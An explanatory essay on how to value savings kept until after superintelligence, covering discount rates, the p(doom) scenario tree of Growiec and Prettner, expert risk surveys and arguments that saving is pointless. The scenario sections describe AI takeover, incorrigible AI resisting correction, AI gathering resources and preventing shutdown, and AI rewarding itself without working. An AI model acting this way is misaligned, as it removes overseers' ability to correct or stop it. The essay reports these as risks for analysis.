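# Scenarios after superintelligence and the present value of long-run resources

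## How to value resources kept until after superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Economists who study its arrival mostly work with a related concept, transformative AI (TAI). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that firms could automate human labour completely. Forecasts of what follows range from human extinction to wealth so abundant that people lack little. In a wide range of outcomes between these extremes, people survive and it still matters a great deal who owns what.

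That range makes it hard for anybody who holds wealth today to decide whether to use it now or keep it until after superintelligence arrives. A forty-year-old worker can spend $10,000 this year or put it into a pension that pays out in the 2050s. A charitable foundation can give its endowment away or keep it invested. A government can cut taxes or build up a national wealth fund. To choose, each needs to estimate what a unit of wealth kept until after superintelligence is worth today, compared with a unit used now.

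Economists value future resources by their present value, the sum that someone would accept now in place of a later payment. Discounting converts the later payment to its present value using a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 5% a year, $100 due in twenty years has a present value of about $38. The reasons behind the rate matter more for resources kept until after superintelligence than for ordinary savings, because superintelligence could change some of those reasons enormously and leave others unchanged.

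### Impatience, extinction and survival

One reason to value later resources less is impatience. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Someone who would rather have a pleasant day this year than an equally pleasant and equally certain day next year has a positive ρ. There is no agreed value for ρ. Growiec and Prettner (2026) use values from 0.2% to 5% a year. Their earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. The experimental figure probably reflects much besides pure impatience.

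Another reason is that there may be nobody left. The extinction hazard, h, is the probability per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived until then. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that humanity still exists at time t. If the hazard is constant,

S(t) = exp(−ht).

If the extinction hazard, h, is 1% a year, humanity has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, a 37% chance of lasting a hundred, and less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred. The expected time until extinction is 1/h, or a hundred years.

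Hazards need not be constant, and for AI this matters over centuries, though little over the length of a pension. Suppose that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction and that life afterwards is perfectly safe. S then falls to 0.90 and stays there. A constant hazard of about 0.21% a year would also bring S down to 0.90 after fifty years, but S would then keep falling, to roughly 0.35 after five hundred.

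The extinction hazard belongs in the discount rate even for someone with no impatience. Growiec and Prettner show this in their 2025 paper with a model that sets pure time preference to zero and separates a person's own death from the death of the species. A selfish person has to escape both to enjoy next year's consumption, so he discounts at roughly the sum of the two risks. In a family whose births replace its deaths, someone will be there to use the money unless everyone dies at once, so only the extinction hazard remains in the family's discount rate. If the yearly risk of individual death is 1% and the extinction hazard is 0.2%, the selfish saver discounts at about 1.2% and the family at 0.2%. Foundations and governments resemble the family here, and the rest of the argument uses the family's discount rate unless it concerns a particular person's retirement.

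Extinction is also narrower than existential risk, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would not be included in h, so the calculation has to account for it separately.

### What an extra dollar does for someone already rich

The remaining reason for discounting is that people may be much richer later, and a dollar does less for the rich. Economists usually describe this with the isoelastic utility function, which turns consumption C into welfare u:

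u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ).

θ is the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. For any θ, one extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−θ), the slope of the utility function.

If a future person is 100 times richer than a person today, an extra dollar is worth 1/100 as much to her at θ = 1 and 1/10,000 as much at θ = 2. So at θ = 1, a dollar invested today that grows to $100 does her as much good as $1 does the person today. At θ = 2, it does only 1% as much good, and would have to grow to $10,000 to break even.

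The curvature θ also determines whether welfare has a ceiling. If C = 1 stands for bare subsistence, the ceiling is 1/(θ−1) for any θ above 1. At θ = 2 the ceiling is therefore 1, and a person with 100 times subsistence already has a welfare of 0.99. At θ = 1 welfare rises without limit, from 4.6 for the same person to 9.2 for someone with 10,000 times subsistence, and so on. Growiec and Prettner try θ values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and prefer those above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion fall there.

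The function may be less reliable so far from present conditions. Economists have estimated θ from people facing ordinary risks and changes in income, and Growiec and Prettner urge caution about applying it to human extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points to a different weakness, which is that if new goods keep appearing, extra money can stay valuable however much people already consume. A rich man in 1800 had run out of things to buy, but antibiotics and air travel later gave his descendants new uses for their money.

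### The Ramsey equation

These reasons combine neatly. Let consumption grow at a steady rate g. Compared with a unit now, a unit that arrives at time t loses a factor exp(−ρt) to impatience and a factor exp(−ht) to the chance that nobody is there. Because C has grown by exp(gt), it loses a further exp(−θgt) to the greater wealth of whoever receives it. Multiplying the factors adds the exponents, which gives the discount rate

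r = ρ + h + θg.

This is the equation of the economist Frank Ramsey, from 1928, with the extinction hazard written out separately.

- ρ is there because people may count later welfare for less.
- h is there because a unit that arrives after extinction helps nobody.
- θg is there because richer people gain less from one more unit.

Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in ρ and use the inverse of the curvature θ, but their equation is the same. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a discount rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. A dollar ten years away is worth 82 cents today at the 2% rate and between 4 and 5 cents at 31%. If θ is 2, growth of 30% gives a rate of 61%, and the dollar is worth about a fifth of a cent. These high rates come almost entirely from the expectation of being richer rather than from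 impatience or fear of extinction.

Officials also use the equation routinely. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows a US Environmental Protection Agency method in which the discount rate rises and falls with economic growth, so that analysts discount a poor future less than a rich one. A varying rate is essential when analysing superintelligence, because no single rate suits a future in which growth might either stagnate or accelerate thirtyfold.

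Uncertainty about growth also gives people a reason to save as a precaution, since an extra dollar matters most in the futures that turn out badly. In Chow and colleagues' derivation, this subtracts ½θ² times the variance of growth from r. With θ = 2 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, r falls by two percentage points. Market interest rates need not follow the simple equation, however. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, builds a model with many kinds of household in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate still falls to near zero. It is therefore safer to read r as the rate at which a given person or planner ought to discount than as a prediction of what bonds will pay.

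### A formula for the saved unit

One discount rate works well when the future is a single path with some noise around it. Superintelligence offers several quite different futures, so it is easier to list them and add up:

V = Σ p_s × R_s × w_s

V is the sum of p_s R_s w_s over the possible outcomes s. Here p_s is the probability of the outcome, and R_s is how much the owner still has in that outcome for each unit saved. The marginal value of a unit (the good that one more unit does) in that outcome, relative to its marginal value now, is w_s. Saving is better than spending now when V exceeds 1.

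This is a slight rearrangement of the standard way to price an asset. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2026) starts from the rule that an asset's price equals its expected payoff, after the payoff in each possible state of the world is multiplied by a discount factor for that state. Finance theory normally assumes that this factor is above zero in every state, because otherwise an investor could get a payoff that is sometimes positive for free. The paper drops that assumption. After extinction, no human investor has any use for a payout, and in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can consume without constraint, one more payout adds nothing. In the paper's model, w is zero in both cases, and the price of a bond doesn't depend on which of the two occurs.

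Such a formula is easy to misapply. The extinction hazard belongs in the probabilities, as an outcome with w = 0, so also discounting the surviving outcomes by h counts it twice. Impatience and growing wealth belong in w. Loss of control belongs in R, because a fund that grows a thousandfold before someone seizes it has an R of zero for its former owner. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but irreversibly lose control over the future and most of its resources. The value of w also depends on whose good the owner cares about. For the worker with a pension, what matters is her own consumption in old age, while for a foundation that gives to the poorest people alive, it is the consumption of those people, however rich the trustees or the average citizen may have become.

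Returns and marginal values also have to be multiplied within each outcome before averaging. Suppose that two outcomes are equally likely. In one, the saved unit grows to 100 units, each worth 1/100 as much as a unit now; in the other, nothing changes. Each outcome contributes one half, so V is exactly 1. Somebody who averaged the returns (50.5) and the marginal values (0.505) separately, then multiplied the averages, would get about 25.5 and wrongly conclude that saving is much better than spending now. This mistake is tempting because high returns on capital and very rich consumers will often occur together.

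If investors in general believed that V was above 1, they would save more, and their extra saving would push returns down until V fell to 1. V equals 1 for a household that has chosen its savings well, a textbook condition that Chow and colleagues use and call the Euler equation. So an argument that a particular saver should hold much more or much less than others do has to rest on a difference between that saver and the market, in beliefs about the outcomes or in what the money is for.

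### Marginal value, total value and the value of survival

V is how much good one more unit of saved resources will do. It is easy to confuse this with the value of the whole future, including the welfare of everyone who will live in it, which is what concerns moral philosophers.

Total welfare after superintelligence can be enormous even if resources saved until then are nearly worthless. Suppose θ is 2 and everyone consumes 100 times subsistence. Each person then has 99% of the highest welfare the function allows, and if many people live this way for a long time, total welfare is immense. Yet an extra unit of consumption is worth only 1/10,000 of what it would be worth to a person at subsistence. In an impoverished society of survivors, total welfare would be small but extra food would be very valuable.

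Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for humanity would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. This differs from a saver's problem because the planner can change h, while a saver takes it as given and adapts to it.

If welfare u per year, the annual hazard h and the rate of impatience ρ are all constant, the discounted value of the whole future is u/(ρ + h). With ρ at 1%, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.5% raises that value from 50 years' worth of welfare to about 67. With ρ at 0.2%, the same cut raises it from about 83 years' worth to about 143. The amount a planner should pay for the cut therefore depends on the total value of the future, and hardly at all on what a marginal dollar will buy in 2100.

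A donor can face both the saver's question and the planner's, because a foundation can spend money today on making extinction less likely. A vast future strengthens the case for spending now, but it doesn't by itself strengthen the case for saving, which requires a future where one more unit of resources still makes a difference.

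## The main scenarios and the probabilities people give them

To work out V, a saver needs a list of the ways superintelligence could turn out, with a probability for each. The most convenient list is the decision tree in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, because multiplying the probabilities along its branches gives the probability of each of its four outcomes. AI researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity.

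### A tree with four endings

Four questions make up the tree:

1. Does TAI arrive within some chosen period? The probability that it does is p1.
2. If TAI arrives, does it take over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere? This has probability p2.
3. If TAI takes over, is it misaligned, with goals that conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity? This has probability p3.
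4. If its goals are good at first, does it resist correction later? This has probability p4.

If TAI doesn't arrive, AI adds a small or moderate amount to economic growth and poses no risk of extinction, a scenario Growiec and Prettner call "more of the same." If TAI arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster but doesn't explode. If AI takes over but has good goals and accepts correction, the result is cornucopia, their word for post-scarcity, and growth could approach 20–30% a year. Any other takeover leads to doom, by which they mean either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

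The fourth question is included because goals that seem good at first can turn out to cause harm. An AI might pursue growth on people's behalf for decades before anyone discovers that the growth releases a deadly pollutant. A corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction, would let people change its goals, but an AI with fixed goals would resist because new goals would make it worse at achieving its current ones.

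Doom can therefore come about in two ways, and its probability is the sum of both:

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4.

An equivalent form is p1p2[1 − (1 − p3)(1 − p4)]. After a takeover, people do well only if the AI both has good goals and stays correctable.

In the case that Growiec and Prettner call "radically agnostic", all four probabilities are 0.5. This gives a 50% chance of no TAI, a 25% chance of TAI without a takeover, and a 25% chance of a takeover. The takeover cases consist of a 12.5% chance that the AI is misaligned from the start, a 6.25% chance that it starts out aligned but can't be corrected, and a 6.25% chance of cornucopia. The first two add up to a p(doom) of 18.75%.

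They give eight other sets of values. Two have a p(doom) close to that of the agnostic set, and the table gives the probabilities of all four endings for each.

| Name of the case | p1, p2, p3, p4 | No TAI | TAI, no takeover | Doom | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
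| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 15.2% | 64.8% |

These scenarios have a similar p(doom) but differ in whether TAI arrives and who controls it. In the agnostic case, TAI may well never come. In "Machines of Loving Grace", it is certain to come and people probably keep control of it. In "Grok Will Know Better", it probably takes over and makes everyone rich.

This difference matters more to a saver than p(doom) does. Suppose, for simplicity, that a saved unit is worth nothing after doom or cornucopia and k in each of the other two endings. V is then 0.75k in the agnostic case, 0.70k in "Machines of Loving Grace" and 0.20k in "Grok Will Know Better", which has the lowest risk of doom.

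Growiec and Prettner pair each case with a public figure's estimate of p(doom), and they chose p1 to p4 themselves so that the total would be close to that estimate. "Machines of Loving Grace", for instance, is paired with the 10–25% estimate of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The values are not anyone's forecast, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

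Much also depends on their claim that growth can't explode while people stay in charge. They argue that managers, politicians and generals think slowly, so an economy that waits for human decisions can grow only so fast. They also doubt that people would stay in charge for long. A firm or an army that hands its decisions to AI gains on rivals that don't, and a capable AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. If they are wrong that slow human decisions limit growth, the scenario tree is missing a branch in which people keep control and still become extremely rich. An extra unit of resources would then be worth much less under human control than their assumption of moderate growth implies.

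### Five ways for a takeover to fail

Growiec and Prettner describe five failure modes, none of which needs the AI to be hostile or conscious:

- Indifference to humans. The AI wants something unrelated to people, such as the paperclips in a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It diverts all energy and materials to that, and people die for lack of both.
- Too narrow a goal. The AI provides some of what people need but its goal leaves out something vital, such as fresh water or oxygen. Because the missing good costs resources and counts for nothing, the AI cuts it to the minimum.
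- Too wide a goal. The AI counts something lethal as good for people. A new and addictive drug that induces bliss is one of their examples.
- Mounting side effects. Rapid growth gradually makes extinction more likely, by way of weapons, pollution or the psychological damage of living without any purpose.
- The AI stops working. People have come to depend on machines they can neither understand nor repair, and then the AI shuts down or finds a way to reward itself without doing its job.

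In their model, indifference kills everyone at once. A goal that is too narrow or too wide can kill everyone either at once or later. With too narrow a goal, for instance, people might live until somebody or something invents a way to supply the other things they want without the vital good. The survival probability S(t) would stay at 1 until that date, then drop to 0. A worker whose pension pays out in the 2050s could have a comfortable retirement before then, but a foundation that plans for centuries would have to take the date into account.

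Side effects produce a rising hazard. In one version that Growiec and Prettner discuss, the hazard is proportional to a power of consumption. If the power is 1 and consumption grows by 25% a year, a hazard that starts at 0.01% a year reaches about 0.9% after twenty years and 8% after thirty. Their calculations use milder versions, including one in which the hazard levels off. A corrigible AI would detect the danger and spend more on safety. Earlier economists had argued that a human society would do the same once it grew rich enough to care.

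Some people might survive a shutdown. They would have to rely on their own labour, perhaps amid violent conflict, and some could rebuild. An extra unit of resources would be worth an enormous amount to people that poor, but only if it were something they could use directly, such as tools or grain. A brokerage account would be worth nothing to them because nobody could run the computers that held it.

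### Between extinction and abundance

Disagreements about savings are mostly about futures in which people survive and wealth still matters. The tree groups many of these into only two branches and puts one of the most important under doom.

The least extreme scenario is slower growth under human control. Growiec and Prettner assume that an economy without a takeover grows 1.75% a year, about the historical rate. After thirty years people would be 1.7 times as rich as now, so at θ = 1 an extra unit of resources would do about 60% as much good as it does now. If growth were 25% a year, they would be about 800 times as rich, and the extra unit would do about 1/800 as much good. Growth with TAI that people managed to control would presumably fall somewhere between these rates, and the value of the extra unit would depend heavily on where.

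Averages can mislead, however, if ownership is concentrated. When machines do all the work, wages could shrink to almost nothing while the income goes to whoever owns the machines, the land and the energy. If an economy were 100 times as rich as today's, and 1% of people owned everything and shared it equally among themselves, each owner would consume 10,000 times today's average. At θ = 1, someone outside that group who lived on savings at today's average standard would gain 10,000 times as much from an extra dollar as an owner would. Her savings from before TAI could matter more to her than anything else she did.

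Ownership may depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power. A government, a company or a small group of people could control the most capable AI systems and no longer need anybody else as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. They might honour old property rights, tax them heavily or cancel them, and choosing good investments would not protect a saver from that decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over several rounds. Even with pragmatic mitigation, they gave the centralisation of power, and separately inequality and unemployment, more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since losses of $100 billion, about a thousandth of a year's world output, were enough to qualify.

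The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked more directly about political power. China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more would join them by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That would fall far short of permanent rule by a few, but it matters for whether courts will still protect an ordinary person's savings.

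Even an AI with good goals might override ownership. Growiec and Prettner point out that "good for humanity" could mean raising total welfare, average welfare, or only the welfare of whoever is worst off. An AI with the last of these goals would take from the rich and give to the poor until everyone consumed the same amount. R would be zero for people who had saved, because they would end up no better off than those who hadn't, even though most people would consider the outcome a great success.

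Permanent disempowerment lies at the edge of this middle range. Growiec and Prettner count it as doom, which makes sense for judging humanity's prospects as a whole. A saver has to distinguish it from extinction, because disempowered people could still benefit from an extra unit of resources if the AI let them keep it. Disempowerment could also happen without an attack, if people handed over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they could not take any of them back.

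How well they would live depends on what the AI left them, but even a tiny share could be large by present standards. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the sun's light, yet this is several thousand times the energy that humanity uses today. People with savings might get more of the human share than people without if the AI took over gradually, through existing companies and courts, because it might then find it easiest to leave old property records in force. If it instead divided things up afresh, it would have little reason to use those records.

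### Would a misaligned superintelligence spare humans anything?

Some people who expect a takeover also expect humanity to survive it, because sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. It could collect nearly all the sun's light and still leave the Earth the half a billionth that reaches it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, thinks the smallness of that share is no reason for an AI to give it up. He compares the AI to billionaires, who do not give $50 to every stranger who could use it, even though $50 is only half a billionth of a $100 billion fortune.

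A small change to the model of Growiec and Prettner makes the disagreement easier to see. In their version of indifference, the AI cares about some other good X and gives human consumption C no weight at all. Suppose that it gives C a tiny weight ε, values both goods with curvature θ, and divides a fixed stock of resources between them. Its best choice is then

C/X = (ε/(1 − ε))^(1/θ).

With ε at one in a million, humans get a millionth of everything if θ = 1 and about a thousandth if θ = 2. If the AI values both X and human consumption linearly, so that the trillionth paperclip matters as much as the first, humans get nothing. So the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people even slightly and whether it has diminishing returns from what it mainly wants.

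People who expect a superintelligence to care a little about humans usually point to its training. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to behave considerately, so traces of human values might survive even in a system whose main goals went wrong. Most people would not wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could leave it alone safely and with little sacrifice. Sceptics answer that humans have destroyed many species and peoples that some humans cared about, because others wanted the land more. But humans also pay for museums and nature reserves, and a superintelligence that spent a similar fraction of its wealth on people could support them very comfortably.

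Timing is a more serious problem for the optimists, because an AI would give up more by sparing humanity early on than it would once it commanded the solar system. Early on, people might still be able to switch the AI off or build a rival to it. The factories it needs for expansion would also be easiest to start on Earth, where their mining and waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI in a hurry might instead store brain scans or genetic data and recreate people when it was convenient, which would preserve humanity but do nothing for anyone alive today, including people who are saving for the future.

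Sparing people would take so few resources that a very small amount of concern for them would be enough. But this is no reason to expect any concern at all, so it can't determine how p3 divides between extinction and disempowerment. That split may matter as much as p3 itself to a foundation that wants to help whoever is alive in 2200.

### Tegmark's and Bostrom's classifications

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible scenarios, several of which fit awkwardly into the tree. In three of them, superintelligence never arrives: a surveillance state forbids it, people return to simpler technology, or humanity destroys itself some other way first. None of the three is much like the present, but all belong in the branch that Growiec and Prettner call "more of the same".

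Tegmark also describes an "enslaved god", a superintelligence that people confine and use to create unimaginable wealth. This scenario combines human control with explosive growth, a combination the tree rules out. His "gatekeeper" is a takeover without an explosion, because the AI interferes only to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. His "zookeeper" scenario is permanent disempowerment, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who resent it. "Descendants", in which humans give way to AIs that they regard as worthy children, is harder to place. It would count as doom in the tree, though some of the people in it would be content.

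Two of Tegmark's pleasant scenarios differ mainly in how they treat property. In the "libertarian utopia", humans and superintelligent machines live together peacefully because property rights protect them. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers) live together peacefully because they have abolished property and introduced a guaranteed income. People who saved would keep their advantage only in the first. Tegmark's list gives no probabilities, but it is a better guide than the tree to what could happen to R.

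Bostrom sorts outcomes by what becomes of humanity's long-run potential. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* has four classes of existential catastrophe:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology that is possible;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly defective;
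- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

An initially aligned AI that can't be corrected would probably fall under subsequent ruination, and permanent disempowerment would probably fall under flawed realisation. Bostrom's classes have little to do with whether anyone would be poor. If humanity lived comfortably but was confined forever to one planet, in a universe that belonged to machines, that could be an existential catastrophe even though pensions were paid in full. A long depression could wipe out savings without being an existential catastrophe. A saver who used the probability of existential catastrophe as the probability that savings become worthless would therefore count some scenarios in which savings keep their value and miss others in which they lose it.

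### How experts spread their probabilities

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is by the research group AI Impacts, with editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one question, respondents estimate the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at every task. They divide 100% among five kinds of outcome: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2022 the median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

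In the 2023 edition, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

A smaller, more recent poll found a similar spread of opinion. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very or fairly good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The sample is too small for differences of a few percentage points to mean much.

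The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel that answers new questions every month. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

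The same survey is relevant to p1. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. The survey defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost, which is less than TAI requires. On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity did, and another 35% that it will matter as much as agriculture or even the rise of humans. They therefore put much of their probability for the next fifteen years on futures in which AI is important but the economy remains recognisable.

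The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for separate answers under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, where rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The overall figures in the table come from insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg column (2026).

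| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities, with overall medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Some of the people who build the systems give much higher ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The estimates of p(doom) that Growiec and Prettner collect range from practically zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Yudkowsky).

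### Why the numbers are weak evidence

The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. The panel's 5% is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far less severe than extinction, so the panel's probability of extinction should be well below 5%. The 5% also leaves out a takeover in which nobody dies, so it could be well below the tree's p(doom). The estimates also cover different periods. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, with a p(doom) of 50%. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026). The two figures may be consistent, since the second covers a single decade and counts only extinction.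 In the same interview, Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Wording can change the answers a lot. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The effect on dates was far larger. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. It is hard to see why machines that outperform people at every task would need another 69 years to be capable of every job. A saver who wants p1 for 2060 would get a high figure from the question about tasks and a low one from the question about occupations.

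The survey's lead researcher defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and blames some of the criticism on a terse write-up of the 2022 edition. But even a perfectly representative sample would show only what AI researchers believe. They are experts in building AI systems, and the outcome question is mostly about politics, economics and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

Many of the questions that forecasting panels answer about the distant future have no clear test, so organisers sometimes ask what the panel itself will later conclude. This encourages members to predict their colleagues' opinions instead of the event. After readers pointed out that an early report had not clearly separated the two kinds of prediction, the institute reworded it and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel. The 80% for artificial general intelligence by 2100 is also a prediction of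 what a panel will conclude.

Good forecasters earn their reputation by correctly predicting the answers to many questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody can build a similar record on human extinction, because no one would be left to score a wrong prediction of survival. Growiec and Prettner repeat this warning about the forecasting site Metaculus. In March 2026, its users gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average probability of 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

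Discussion doesn't seem to bring people's estimates closer quickly either. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked together for short-term events that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. There is no neutral way to combine the two figures. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. A median can be even worse, because with two groups this far apart it depends mostly on how many people the organisers invited from each.

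V is not very sensitive to the probability of extinction. If that probability rises from 5% to 10% and all the other outcomes shrink in proportion, V falls by only about 5%. Shifting five percentage points from moderate growth to abundance would lower V by about as much, and experts disagree by far more than five points about how to divide the probability between those two outcomes. Surveys barely cover this question. A researcher who ticks "extremely good" might have in mind a world where everyone has everything and savings are nearly worthless, or one where everyone is healthy, the owners of capital are a million times richer than the rest, and savings could be extremely valuable.

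## The view that savings will be worth little after superintelligence

Some people expect superintelligence to lead to either human extinction or post-scarcity, and conclude that they should use their money now in either case. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to spend the savings. If there is post-scarcity, everybody will have what they want whether they saved or not. Either way w is close to zero, so a saved unit does almost no good however much it grows. The argument doesn't depend on which outcome is more likely, so it appeals to both optimists and pessimists.

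Steven Adler, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, was thinking of the first ending. When he announced his departure, he wrote that thinking about how much to save for retirement made him wonder whether humanity would "even make it to that point" (Fortune, 2025). He didn't say he had stopped saving. A milder response to the same fear than stopping is to keep paying into a pension but spend more freely.

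Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects the second ending. He made his best-known remarks on a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, dated 6 January 2026 in a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter." He predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, that medical care would be better within five years than anything now available, and that people would eventually receive an income that let them have whatever they wanted.

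IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* quotes Musk as saying that if "any" of the podcast's predictions were true, saving for retirement would be irrelevant. That condition is weak, because some of the predictions could come true and make saving more important. Better medicine, for instance, would mean more years of retirement to pay for. Musk repeated his advice not to save in a post on X in late October, calling saving for the distant future "pointless".

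Musk's forecast also depends on politics. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* explains that he wants governments to send people a "universal high income" once AI has taken their jobs, but it remains unclear how they would fund it and how much they would pay. When Musk told The Economist that money would be irrelevant by 2036, the investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). If the machines produced plenty but the payments never came, the result would be an intermediate outcome in which savings might be most of what a person without a wage had.

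### Kokotajlo's version

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, makes a more careful version of the argument. He claims that saving money to spend after artificial general intelligence is a bad strategy even if the later economy runs on money, and he doesn't claim that money will disappear.

Several of his reasons concern R, the amount the saver would still own. A centrally planned economy might have no use for money. Humans might lose control of the AI. If humans kept control, the people in charge might redistribute wealth equally, or they might create a new hierarchy in which good relations with the leaders of the winning AI project mattered more than earlier savings. The saver might also die in a war over AI.

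He also expects w to be low even if every dollar survives. A planet might cost what a house costs today, but owning a whole planet would hardly be better than owning half of one. By contrast, living in a cheap flat for decades to save money makes a large difference to a person's life now.

The planet example is more convincing for comfort than for longevity. If money bought extra years of life, half a planet might buy half as many as a whole one. Kokotajlo accepts this, provided that people value additional years almost as much as the ones they already have, and that lifespan depends on wealth and isn't a right that governments guarantee. In the utility function, θ would then be close to 0, and w would stay close to 1 however rich the person became. Others make the same point about paying to become more intelligent or energetic, if technology ever allows it.

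People who want to use their money to make AI safer have a further reason to spend it early, because money can reduce the risk of a catastrophe only before the catastrophe happens or the danger passes. This gives them no reason to save for afterwards, but they could still have reason to save for a few years and spend everything shortly before superintelligence arrives.

### Alexander's thin strip

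The argument from the two extremes leaves out the intermediate outcomes, which the blogger Scott Alexander addresses in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who hasn't become rich before AI makes human labour worthless will be stuck in a "permanent underclass". He describes the outcomes in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of post-scarcity.

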